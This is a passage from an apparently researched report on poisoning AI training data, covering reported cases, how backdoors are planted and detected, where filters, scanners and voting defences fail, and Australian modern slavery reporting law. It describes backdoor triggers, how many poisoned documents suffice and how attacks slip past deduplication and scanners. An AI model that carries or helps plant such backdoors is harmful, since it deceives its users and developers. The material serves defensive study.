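| Demos, reported by InternetUA | 3,000 | About one in six supported or amplified the front organisation's claims; 52% refuted them |
| GDI | 256 | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even on questions drawn from propaganda |

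The choice of questions explains much of the spread, since GDI looked for data voids that most users never reach. But data voids can't be the whole explanation, because hostile sources in the Latvian study appeared most often on well-documented subjects. Pravda accounted for only 1 per cent of the citations of hostile sources, and most of the rest led to openly Russian state media and institutions. Exposure also didn't rise before the election, which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take as a sign that how the assistants chose sources mattered more than a coordinated campaign.

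None of these results distinguishes what a model learned in training from what it had just looked up. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of answers, but concluded that outsiders have too little access to data to assess large-scale grooming.

### Propaganda written for people

There is better evidence that ordinary state media have changed commercial models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese state-coordinated news with CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, shared long passages with the state-coordinated news, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the matches were on known government or news sites,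 so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text from other sites that had copied it.

Commercial models could complete between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the distinctive state-media phrases that researchers tried, which suggests that the models' training data included those phrases. To test the effect of such text, the researchers further pretrained a small open model on news scripted by the government. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. This may be because Chinese text as a whole is more favourable to China, but scripted news had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on the same subjects.

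Waight and colleagues call the mechanism "conceptually similar" to data poisoning, but they believe the influence so far has been unintentional. Governments wrote this material for human readers, so it isn't poisoning unless someone starts producing it for models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb, another collection drawn from web crawls, where they made up as much as 17.8 per cent of the text in Uyghur. Messing, who co-wrote the study with Waight, later found that newer models complete the state-media phrases more often than the older ones did.

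### Insiders, contractors and malicious files

People with direct access to a model's training can interfere with it more than any website can. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project's models. It said that its commercial models were unaffected and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about US$1.1 million. Accounts of the case describe tampering with software and disrupting training runs, but no attempt to teach a model anything, so this was insider sabotage but, on the available evidence, not data poisoning.

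Labelling contractors have submitted bad work in large quantities, usually to get paid for less effort. In June 2025, *Inc.* magazine reported that, according to internal documents from Scale AI, a large labelling company, contractors on a project for Google's chatbot had submitted gibberish, wrong information and text generated by ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarising task. Such work can damage a model, but the workers don't care what the model learns. These cases do show that people hired to supply honest labels can submit a great deal of false material.

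Malicious uploads to public model sites are fairly common, but most contain ordinary malware. The fake model that ThreatRoundup reported stole passwords through software in its files, and Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* mentions malware in Hugging Face's top trending repository in May 2026. Reports often call these models poisoned, though the malware works regardless of what the model has learned. PoisonGPT, which the French company Mithril Security uploaded in 2023 as a demonstration, did give a false answer about the first moon landing, but otherwise behaved normally. The company made it by editing the model's weights, without using poisoned data.

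The table places each main case at the furthest point that the public evidence supports.

| Case | Attempt to poison | Reached training data | Changed a model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Confirmed by Microsoft | Probably | Its output changed, perhaps partly through repetition |
| False reports to Gmail | Confirmed by Google | Probably | Not reported |
| Altered ransomware files | Likely, but purpose unknown | Yes, according to MITRE | Yes, according to MITRE |
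| Nightshade | Open | Very probably | Unknown |
| Poison Fountain | Open | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reddit community | Open | Unknown | Unknown; its known success came through search |
| Pravda network | Strongly suspected | Reached a major source of it | Unproven |
| Chinese state media | None shown | Yes | Probably |
| ByteDance intern | Sabotage, with no sign of poisoned data | No evidence | No, according to ByteDance |
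| Labelling spam | No, the motive was pay | Probably | Unknown |
| Malware on model sites | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Evidence of harm is weaker still. Tay posted abuse that people read, and Microsoft lost a product. The other cases include no documented injury or financial loss caused by what a model learned from poisoned data.

### Is there a confirmed case of label poisoning?

Google had already described spammers mislabelling email on a large scale when Falk and Brown wrote in 2023 that there was no evidence of label poisoning having occurred. Their statement was wrong in general, but they were concerned with paid workers who label data for language models. None of the well-documented incidents up to December 2026 is a confirmed case of label poisoning by such workers. The contractors' spam is the closest, but it was not intended to poison a model.

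The available counts don't establish how common poisoning is. Vectra AI, which sells security software, found no figure in any survey it checked, but a 2025 survey by IO, a British compliance company, does give one. Of about 3,000 security managers in the UK and US, 26 per cent said that their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the previous year. That figure is hard to believe as it stands, because relatively few organisations train models and poisoning is difficult even for specialists to detect. Respondents may have been thinking of misleading search results, prompt injection or plain bad data, and nobody checked their answers. MITRE's catalogue gives more detail on each case, but it can't be used to calculate a rate because it mixes real attacks with researchers' demonstrations and depends on what people choose to report.

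### What the silence proves

The lack of confirmed cases could mean that attacks are rare or that they go unnoticed. A simple calculation helps to separate the two. Suppose that each successful attack has an independent chance d of coming to light with good evidence. The chance that n attacks all stay hidden is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If each successful attack independently has a probability d of coming to light, the probability that none of n attacks does is (1 − d)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when n = log 0.05 / log(1 − d), which is about 3/d when d is small. If half of all successful attacks came to light, more than about four would be unlikely to go entirely unreported. If only one in a hundred did, about 300 could have happened without any being reported.

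The value of d depends on the kind of attack. An attack that made a popular chatbot abusive or useless would be noticed within hours, as happened with Tay, so such attacks on large commercial models must be rare. A backdoor is designed to pass ordinary tests, and its victims may see only one strange answer or a command that looks like a bug. A developer who found one would have little to gain from announcing it. The lack of reported backdoors is therefore very weak evidence that they are rare.

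Active searches for poisoning are more informative than a lack of reports, but there have been few. Carlini and colleagues searched for malicious images on expired domains and found none, but they covered only one route into two data sets.

Attackers also have practical reasons to leave training data alone. The hot-dog hoax took 20 minutes and worked within a day. To influence pretraining, an attacker has to get past crawlers and filters, wait months for a new model and hope that later training doesn't undo the effect. Alyukov and colleagues point out that malicious groups routinely use AI for simpler jobs, such as writing phishing messages, translating text and adapting malware. A criminal who wants passwords can put malware in a model's files without changing what the model learns.

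These reasons apply most to people who want quick results, and less to protesters, who may not mind failing, or to insiders, who can bypass the crawlers and filters. Unlike a planted web page, poisoned training data can still have an effect after the page is gone. An intelligence service might consider that worth a long wait, and if it never used its backdoor, there would be almost nothing to report.

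## How poisoning is detected and contained, and what records that takes

Developers can try to defend against poisoning before they collect data, while they store and clean it, during training, or once the model is finished. The early defences take fairly few resources but depend on knowing where the data came from. The later ones depend less on that knowledge, but most either take a lot of resources or are unreliable.

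### Choosing sources

The simplest defence is to leave doubtful material out. A developer can block certain websites, buy data under contract, or draw more heavily on sources it trusts. In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, 80 per cent of the training text comes from high-confidence sources, 15 per cent from trusted news and 5 per cent from forums. If an attacker wrote one in every thousand forum posts, those posts would make up 0.005 per cent of the mixture. But a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share, so the mixture helps only if it also reduces the total number of the attacker's posts that the model is trained on. Anyone who can alter the percentages can undo the protection, so the coalition wants developers to keep a tamper-proof record of them.

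Blocking a website doesn't block its text if other sites have copied it, as they had with most of the Chinese state media that Waight and colleagues found in training data. A reputable website may also host data that its owner didn't make. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, gives the example of a university website that offers data sets for testing image recognition. The university may have made them itself, or it may let outsiders upload whatever they like, and a developer who relies on the university's name needs to find out which.

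### Hashes and signatures

After choosing a source, a developer can use hashes to check that nobody has changed the files since the publisher recorded the hashes. Hashing the list of hashes produces one short code that can cover millions of files. But an intruder who breaks into the publisher's site may replace both the files and the hashes, and every check will then pass.

A digital signature closes this gap. The publisher signs the list with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An intruder who changes the list can't sign the new version without stealing the secret key as well.

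The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, warns in its guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) that neither method detects poison added before the data was published. A Wikipedia snapshot that includes a vandalised article still has a valid hash. Strict checking also discards good data, as it did with the CC3M images.

A fuller version would have everyone who collects, cleans or labels the data sign a record of what they received and what they passed on. An investigator could then identify the step where the data changed. The directorate said that tools for tracking every change to a data set were still in development. Even with such tools, a dishonest supplier could sign a false record.

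### Filtering and removing duplicates

Filters look for poison in the content itself. Some search for unusual words or unreadable text, some group similar examples and pick out the odd ones, and some have a language model judge each example. Labels need their own checks, such as hidden test questions.

Removing duplicates limits attackers who post the same page many times. Software finds exact copies by comparing hashes and near copies by looking for long runs of shared words. If an attacker puts one page on 250 sites, the developer keeps only one copy. But the attacker can easily have a language model write 250 different versions. The documents that Souly and colleagues used would probably have survived this step too, because each combined a different snippet of text with different random tokens. A filter for unreadable text would have had a better chance of catching them.

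Filtering takes computing power, but the amount can be manageable. The defence in *SCOUT* (2025) trains a small extra model on part of the data, which increased the training time of three compact language models by 24 per cent on average.

The bigger problem is that poisoned examples need not look suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences that work on the data, including having another model paraphrase every example, and none consistently stopped their attack. Even a language model given a full description of the attack could not reliably filter out the poisoned examples. Filters remain useful against crude attacks and low-quality data, but a data set that passes them may still be poisoned.

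### Letting many models vote

Some training methods limit the influence of any one example, for instance by capping how much each example can change the weights. This prevents a single extreme example from dominating, but the effects of many poisoned examples that push the weights in the same direction can still add up.

Another method, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), comes with a mathematical guarantee. It uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of several parts, trains a separate model on each part and has the models vote on every answer. Adding one poisoned example therefore changes only one part, and at most one vote.

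Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and the models have to classify a picture. The top answer gets 700 votes, the runner-up gets 200, and other answers share the remaining 100. The most an attacker can achieve with one added example is to make one model switch from the top answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap of 500 votes by two. After 250 such examples, both answers have 450 votes. If n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two answers, the attacker needs about

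(n₁ − n₂)/2

added examples. Whether 250 are enough or it takes 251 depends on how the system breaks ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it takes the old version out of one part and may put the new version into another, so 125 alterations might suffice.

This guarantee holds even if nobody finds the poison or knows what the attacker wants. It is cautious because it assumes that a single poisoned example can take over a model. The result happens to match the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoors, but in their experiments 100 documents were not enough to plant one in the smallest model. An attacker who had to get more than 100 documents into each of 250 parts would need over 25,000.

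The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a thousandth of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures. When they split the data into 50 parts, the models' vote was right for 70 per cent of test pictures, but this fell to 45 per cent with 1,000 parts. Even with 50 parts, the system could guarantee a correct answer for half the test pictures only if an attacker made no more than nine changes to the training data.

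The method is impractical for large language models. Splitting 11 trillion tokens among 1,000 models gives each one 11 billion, enough for about 550 million parameters at the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Voting can't supply knowledge or skills that none of these models has learned. Training them needn't take more compute than training one model on all the data, but all 1,000 have to run for every answer. The votes on each token also have to be counted before the models generate the next one, because changing one token can change everything that follows.

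Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted the method to language models and measured its drawbacks. They also calculated how hard it is to force one particular wrong answer. In the example above, if the attacker's chosen answer started with only 20 votes, the attacker would have to switch about 340 models to that answer instead of 250.

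Their largest experiment used 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 100 of the 50,000 examples to choose the right software tool for a task. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the system choose a different tool. Together, the copies chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. But on one graphics processor, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would reduce the time but not the total computing. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data, so if the original model had a backdoor from pretraining, all 500 copies would start with it.

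A vote among fewer models may be practical. Ghitu and Wicker also split a set of human preference ratings among 20 copies of a model and poisoned 10 per cent of the ratings. An attack meant to make the answers mention Tesla worked 48.9 per cent of the time on a single model and 5.7 per cent on the group. With 20 votes the guarantee covers fewer than ten poisoned ratings, so the protection seen in this experiment might not hold against a different attack.

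The method suits label poisoning much better. If a developer doubts only the labels, every model can learn from all the pictures, and only the labels have to be split. With 1,000 parts, this version classified 89 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and for half of them Levine and Feizi could guarantee the right answer against an attacker who changed up to 392 labels.

### Scanning the finished model

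People who download a model usually can't see its training data, so they can only examine the model itself. Most scanners either search for the trigger or look for traces of the backdoor in the weights.

Microsoft released a method of the first kind, a scanner, in February 2026. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models are especially likely to repeat the poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger changes which words the model attends to and makes its output much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, so the fragment doesn't have to contain the whole trigger.

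According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and gave no false alarms on 13 clean models. The clean sample is small, and a scanner with a 20 per cent false-alarm rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them. Even a 1 per cent rate would cause trouble on a public site. If Hugging Face scanned its 3.27 million models and one in 10,000 had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about 33,000 clean models and fewer than 300 backdoored ones.

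The method also works less well when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind it on a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of searching for backdoor triggers, using about 800 models built with backdoors and ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt until the model misbehaves found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Testing candidates one by one found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included it among the roughly 24,000 candidates, whereas a real defender would have to guess it. Trying every single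 token is feasible, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a two-token trigger could be any of 10 billion pairs. The defender also has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. No method reliably found every backdoor, although some poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak, which could serve as a warning.

Examining a model's weights can reveal a backdoor without a search for its trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed those of clean models. This method flagged every backdoored model in the study, but in one test it also flagged two of six clean models, which had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Correcting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms, and the method still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. But its threshold for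 one family of models rested on a single clean example. The method requires clean models for comparison, and knowing the suspect model's training settings would help.

Customers who can use a model only through an online service can't inspect its weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed models their own output as the next input, which revealed a trigger in about 2 per cent of attempts. If each attempt independently had the same chance of revealing a trigger, 100 attempts would find one 89 per cent of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm on about 16 per cent of clean models. In practice the chance varied between models, reaching 7 per cent in one, so 100 attempts would be enough for only some models.

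IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on backdoor detection from 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that examining weights becomes much less effective as models grow. Searching for triggers worked better but took a lot of computing, and the report considers traditional methods infeasible for today's large language models. It also found that clean models can develop similar weaknesses by themselves. For example, a classifier that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them. Detecting such a shortcut reveals a real fault but is not evidence of an attack.

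### Training the poison out

A developer that suspects a backdoor can train the model further on clean data. The earlier experiments showed that this weakens some backdoors and leaves others almost unchanged. Microsoft also cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

More specialised training can help. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better removal with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal signals to bring out bad behaviour and then trains the model to resist it, without the developer needing to know the trigger. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the defenders planted their own triggers, then trained the model to neutralise the backdoors. Average attention to the attacker's trigger fell clearly, from 0.37 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.48 to 0.43 in another, but much of the trace remained.

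Developers can also prune or compress a model to try to disable anything an attacker has hidden in it, though the Australian Signals Directorate warns that this often reduces performance. Reese and colleagues regard removing it completely without damaging the model as an unsolved problem. The surest remedy is to delete the poisoned examples and retrain from a point before the model saw them. This can be extremely expensive for a large model, and it is possible only if the developer knows which examples to delete.

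### What governments ask of developers

Official guidance favours prevention. In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to use reputable sources, check hashes and signatures, clean the data, and test models before and after release. It also suggested training several models on different data and investigating any that behave differently from the rest.

In March 2026, the directorate released a longer edition of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* with New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The new edition advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until it has passed automated tests, to maintain an AI bill of materials (an inventory of an AI system's components), and to investigate their suppliers' security and data handling. It also says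 that training several models may be impractical for lower-risk uses.

The first edition cited research in which about 25 per cent of organisations had been victims of poisoning, a figure similar to the doubtful one from IO's survey. The second edition says only "several organisations". Both state that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, but neither describes a case.

This advice is most useful to an organisation that buys data or models from a few identifiable suppliers. It is harder to apply to pretraining, where the text comes from millions of websites. The October edition advises readers to treat everything from the web as untrusted, but a developer of a large language model can hardly avoid using web data.

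Ordinary security standards have a similar gap. Sherman compared the risks to AI data with existing controls from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and found that access limits, monitoring and encryption already address many of the risks. Poisoned training data and backdoors were the two clear exceptions. Access limits and encryption can keep an intruder away from stored data, but they don't help when the developer's own crawler collects poisoned data. Sherman recommends filtering and testing for these risks, along with "Know Your Supplier" checks modelled on banks' checks on their customers. A developer can investigate a labelling firm this way, but someone who takes over an expired domain isn't the developer's supplier in any normal sense.

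### The records that defenders need

Good records are most useful after somebody has found a problem. If a developer discovers a poisoned page and has recorded its source and time of collection, it can check everything else it took from the same site around then. If it also recorded which models trained on that data, it knows which ones to test, withdraw or retrain. Without these records, it can remove the page it found but can't trace others collected with it. Even good records can't show that a web page is true or that a labeller is honest.

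The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest for each data set that lists its sources and their versions, hashes, contents and every processing step. It also recommends that developers log each change to stored data. For labels, developers need records of who rated what and who assigned the work. A code for each labeller is enough for most purposes, as long as the labelling firm can link it to a person if necessary.

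A law on training data helps defenders to the extent that it makes somebody create these records and share them with the people who need them:

| Record | What it should include | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Address, publisher and version; for data written by a model, which model | Choosing sources, and finding other material from a bad one |
| Time of collection | When the developer downloaded each item | Spotting changes of ownership and badly timed edits |
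| Hash | A code for each item, signed by the publisher if possible | Detecting later changes and exact duplicates |
| Handler | Each person, company or program that changed the data, and what they changed | Tracing tampering to a particular step |
| Labeller identity | A code for each labeller, the items they labelled, and who assigned them | Finding coordinated errors, and splitting labels for a vote |
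| Use in training | Which models used the data, their starting checkpoints and their settings | Deciding which models to scan or retrain |

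## How modern slavery reporting law works and how well it is obeyed

Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018, which Falk and Brown wanted to apply to AI, requires large organisations to report on the risk of slavery in their business and supply chains, but not to reduce it. The largest companies now write much better statements than they did at first, though there is little evidence that workers are better off. The government plans to make it a crime for a large company to fail to prevent modern slavery in its supply chain.

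### Who must report, and on what

Australia's *Modern Slavery Act 2018* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2024) covers any organisation with a consolidated revenue of at least A$100 million a year that is Australian or carries on business in Australia. Consolidated revenue includes the revenue of every company the organisation controls, so a parent company with ten subsidiaries that each earn A$12 million has to report, although none of the subsidiaries would have to on its own. The federal government reports on its own departments, and smaller organisations can report voluntarily.

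A foreign company that operates only through an Australian subsidiary doesn't have to report, according to the Modern Slavery Statements Register's *Resources*, a page of official guidance. The subsidiary does, but only if it and the companies it controls have combined revenue of at least A$100 million. A multinational that earns billions elsewhere may therefore not have to report in Australia.

The Act defines modern slavery mainly by referring to existing crimes. It covers slavery, servitude, forced labour, debt bondage, deceptive recruiting, forced marriage and human trafficking. Australian definitions apply even when the abuse happens abroad. The Act also covers the worst forms of child labour, as defined in an international convention.

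Paying workers very little, or less than the legal minimum, isn't modern slavery on its own, but it can be part of forced labour if the employer also stops people from leaving. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Strengthening Australia's legislative response to modern slavery in supply chains* (2026) gives an invented example of a farming business that gets its pickers from a labour-hire firm at rates far below the legal minimum. The firm has also taken the workers' passports, withheld their wages and threatened them with losing their jobs and accommodation if they try to leave. Investigators in the example conclude that this is forced labour and debt bondage.

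Under the Act, a modern slavery statement must meet seven criteria. It must identify the company and describe its structure, operations and supply chains. It must describe the risks of modern slavery in those operations and supply chains, what the company has done to assess and address them, and how it judges whether its actions are working. It must also explain how the company consulted the businesses it owns or controls, and include anything else the company considers relevant.

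None of these criteria requires a company to name its suppliers or to say how far down the supply chain it has looked. The Act doesn't define "supply chains" either. Under official guidance quoted in the consultation paper, they cover any products and services, "including labour", that contribute to what the company sells, and extend beyond direct suppliers. But the register's guidance lets each company decide how much information to ask its suppliers for.

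### What happens to a company that ignores the Act

Suppose a company's financial year ended on 30 June 2026. Its board must approve the statement, a board member must sign it, and the company must submit it by the end of December. If it misses the deadline, the minister can ask it in writing to explain why, fix the failure, or both, and must give it at least 28 days. If the company does neither, the minister can publish its name and details of its failure, which could happen in about February 2027. The company could ask a tribunal to review that decision.

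The Act provides no fine for filing late, filing a poor statement or filing nothing. A company can also easily avoid being named, because it fails to comply with a request for an explanation only if it gives none in time. On that wording, a weak explanation seems to be enough unless the minister has also asked for remedial action. According to the register's guidance, officials will first try to help a company that hasn't complied, and the minister may name it in "particularly bad instances".

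Anyone can read the statements for free online, on the Modern Slavery Statements Register. The minister must publish every statement that meets the requirements and may also publish ones that don't, so a company's presence on the register doesn't prove that it has complied with the Act. A company can replace its statement with a revised version but must describe the changes.

Since 2024 Australia has also had an Anti-Slavery Commissioner, who advises businesses, supports research and argues for changes to the law. The Act bars the commissioner from investigating individual cases of suspected slavery.

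### Reporting laws, due-diligence laws and import bans

Suppose a company learns that a supplier is keeping workers' passports. Under a reporting law, the company may have to describe the risk, but it doesn't have to make the supplier stop. Under a due-diligence law, it has to take reasonable steps to end the practice and, where appropriate, help remedy the harm. Under an import ban, the authorities can stop the supplier's goods from entering the country, whatever the company has published or done.

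Governments that pass reporting laws expect investors, customers and campaigners to compare companies' statements and put pressure on those that do badly. Australia also had a practical reason for starting with disclosure. According to *Proposed modern slavery reforms to reshape corporate compliance obligations* (Phillips, Ryan and Harvey, 2026), the government said when it introduced the law that businesses struggled to see where goods came from, particularly beyond their direct suppliers. It therefore chose a cautious approach, with a review after three years.

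Britain's older reporting law, section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015, covers businesses with an annual turnover above £36 million, according to LexBlog. It only recommends topics for a company's statement, whereas Australia's law makes them compulsory. When an independent review reported in 2019, a British company could comply by declaring that it had taken no steps against modern slavery. The reviewers wanted to end this option, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK govt. publishes independent review of Modern Slavery Act* (2019).

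France, Germany, Norway and Switzerland have due-diligence laws, according to the Australian Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Recommendations to strengthen Australia's modern slavery laws* (2026). These laws generally require large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains, deal with the most severe first, and prevent or remedy them where they can. Within Australia, government bodies in the state of New South Wales must also take reasonable steps to keep modern slavery out of the goods and services they buy, on which the state spends about A$40 billion a year.

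The European Union passed a due-diligence law and then cut it back before it took effect. *Keeping up with human rights due diligence in 2026* (Turnbull, Banyasz and colleagues, 2026) describes the changes, which entered into force in March 2026. The original directive would have covered EU companies with 1,000 employees and a turnover of €450 million. The thresholds are now 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, and the turnover threshold for non-EU companies has also risen to €1.5 billion. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law. They must set penalties, but fines can't exceed 3 per cent of the parent group's turnover, or €45 million for a group with a turnover of €1.5 billion.

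The amended directive also drops the EU-wide rules for suing companies, so a worker's chances of compensation will depend more on national law. Turnbull and colleagues still expect the directive to affect companies below the thresholds, because the companies it covers will ask their suppliers for evidence.

The United States has actively enforced a ban on imports made with forced labour since 2016, and an EU ban will start in 2027, according to Corrs' *Failure to prevent modern slavery in supply chains*. Australia has no such ban, and its Anti-Slavery Commissioner warns that it could become a dumping ground for goods that other countries reject, such as certain bicycles, seafood and clothing that the US restricts. A ban enforced by customs officers is poorly suited to data labelling, because labels can be sent to the buyer over the internet.

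| Law | Who or what it covers | What it requires | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Act | Organisations with revenue of at least A$100 million | An annual statement that meets set criteria | The minister can ask for an explanation or remedy, then name the company |
| UK section 54 | Businesses with turnover above £36 million | An annual statement, with recommended topics | A court can order it to publish one |
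| EU directive, as amended | EU companies with 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover; foreign companies with €1.5 billion | Finding, preventing and remedying abuses | Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover |
| US import ban | Goods made with forced labour | Keeping the goods out of the country | Customs can hold the goods |

### How many companies comply, and how well

In Britain, which has the longer record, the 2019 review estimated that around 40 per cent of the companies covered by section 54 weren't complying at all. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaigning organisation, then assessed more than 16,000 statements over five years. Its *UK Modern Slavery Act missed opportunities and urgent lessons* also reports that 40 per cent of companies persistently failed to comply, and that no company had faced an injunction or administrative penalty for failing to report.

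The British government announced in January 2021 that it would introduce fines, according to the research centre Modern Slavery PEC. In October 2025, it was still promising to review penalties, the turnover threshold and the reporting rules, according to LexBlog.

Studies of the Australian Act have mostly graded statements by large listed companies. In 2021, researchers at Monash University assessed 239 of the 300 largest companies on the Australian stock exchange and gave only six an A. *More than a third of ASX companies fail on modern slavery disclosure* (Bragg, 2021) reports that 36 per cent of the statements failed, but also that 97 of the 239 companies did, which would be 41 per cent. On either figure, more than a third of the companies had published very little of use.

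The largest listed companies have improved a good deal since then. In the first reporting year, 3 per cent of statements from the 100 largest earned an A (Medianet, 2024). In the 2024 edition, 56 statements earned an A and only seven got an E or an F, according to Monash University's *Modern Slavery Disclosure Quality Report reveals a rise in Australian reporting standards*.

ACSI's *Compliance without ambition* (2023), a study commissioned by a group of pension funds, was less encouraging. It gave the statements of the 200 largest listed companies an average score of 44 per cent, up eight percentage points from 2021. The two studies used different scales and covered different years, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress.

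Higher grades could mean that companies are doing more about slavery, or that they have learned what graders look for. The grades also provide little information about unlisted companies, which attract less attention from investors, and none about companies that should have filed a statement and didn't.

### Whether reporting has helped workers

John McMillan, a former Australian information commissioner, led the review that the Act required after three years. His *Report of the statutory review of the Modern Slavery Act 2018 (Cth)*, which reached Parliament in May 2023, examined whether a law of this kind could be effective at all and whether companies were taking it seriously. It found "no hard evidence" that the Act had caused meaningful change for people living in modern slavery, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Independent review of the Modern Slavery Act recommends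 overhaul of the law* (2023).

This lack of evidence doesn't prove that the Act had no effect. Studies that grade companies' statements don't measure the effect on workers. That would require comparing conditions at reporting companies' suppliers with conditions at similar businesses elsewhere, or following the same workplaces from before the law took effect.

The Anti-Slavery Commissioner cites an estimate that Australia imports US$17.4 billion worth of products a year that are at risk of involving forced labour. Yet in six years of reporting under the Act, only a small number of organisations had disclosed finding or remedying a case. Most companies are either not finding cases or not publishing the ones they find. The Act gives them little reason to look hard or report what they find, because reporting a case risks bad publicity and a company that doesn't look can still file a clean statement.

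Some companies do report problems. *"Red tape": Modern Slavery Act overhaul worries industry* (Kelly, 2026) describes two disclosures from the clothing trade. Country Road Group found during a routine factory visit that a supplier was secretly using an unapproved workshop with dangerous conditions. It decided that fixing the workshop wasn't feasible and moved production to a site it had checked. The bootmaker R.M. Williams dropped a supplier that refused to take part in its transparency work. Neither company reported modern slavery in these cases, and both responses protected the buyer more clearly than they helped the workers. Monash found that some companies had dropped suppliers over modern slavery, though most were trying to resolve the problem.

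McMillan made 30 recommendations. The most important was to require companies to run a due-diligence system, which would make the Act more than a reporting law. Another was to lower the revenue threshold to A$50 million, as HSF Kramer's *Australian Modern Slavery Act to move into a new phase* (2023) reports. In December 2024 the government accepted 25 of the recommendations, at least in part or in principle, but wanted to consult further before making major changes.

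### Stricter guidance since March 2026

The government has already tightened its reading of the existing Act. Under supplementary guidance from March 2026, which Turnbull and colleagues summarise, a company must describe its risk of modern slavery and doesn't comply if it merely asserts that the risk is low. The government also encourages companies to admit the limits of their assessment and to show how the risk has changed from year to year.

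A company now has to describe how it carries out its due-diligence process, because merely mentioning the process no longer counts. A company that is just starting can comply by saying so and listing the steps it has taken. Earlier guidance suggested that a company could just state that it had consulted its subsidiaries, but the example in the new guidance also describes how, for instance by sending them a questionnaire or holding briefings.

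These changes make empty statements easier to identify, but they don't add a penalty. As before, a company that writes only that its risk is low may receive a request from the minister and may be named.

### The proposed offence

On 16 July 2026 Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, announced a criminal offence for companies with revenue above A$100 million that fail to prevent modern slavery in their supply chains. Rowland explained in *Albanese Government combatting modern slavery* that a company would have a defence if it could show it had taken reasonable steps. The government also intends to introduce civil penalties for companies that break the existing reporting rules.

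The announcement followed a US tariff threat (BSS, *Australia to toughen modern slavery penalty after US tariff threat*, 2026). According to Phillips and colleagues, the US has since imposed tariffs on countries, including Australia, that it says don't enforce bans on forced-labour imports. The new offence would pressure companies, but it wouldn't give customs officers the power to stop goods.

The consultation paper that followed in August uses Australia's offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery as a starting point for a new offence. Prosecutors would first have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that somebody had committed slavery, servitude, forced labour or debt bondage, but they wouldn't need to have convicted that person. The new offence would cover fewer abuses than the Act and leave out deceptive recruiting.

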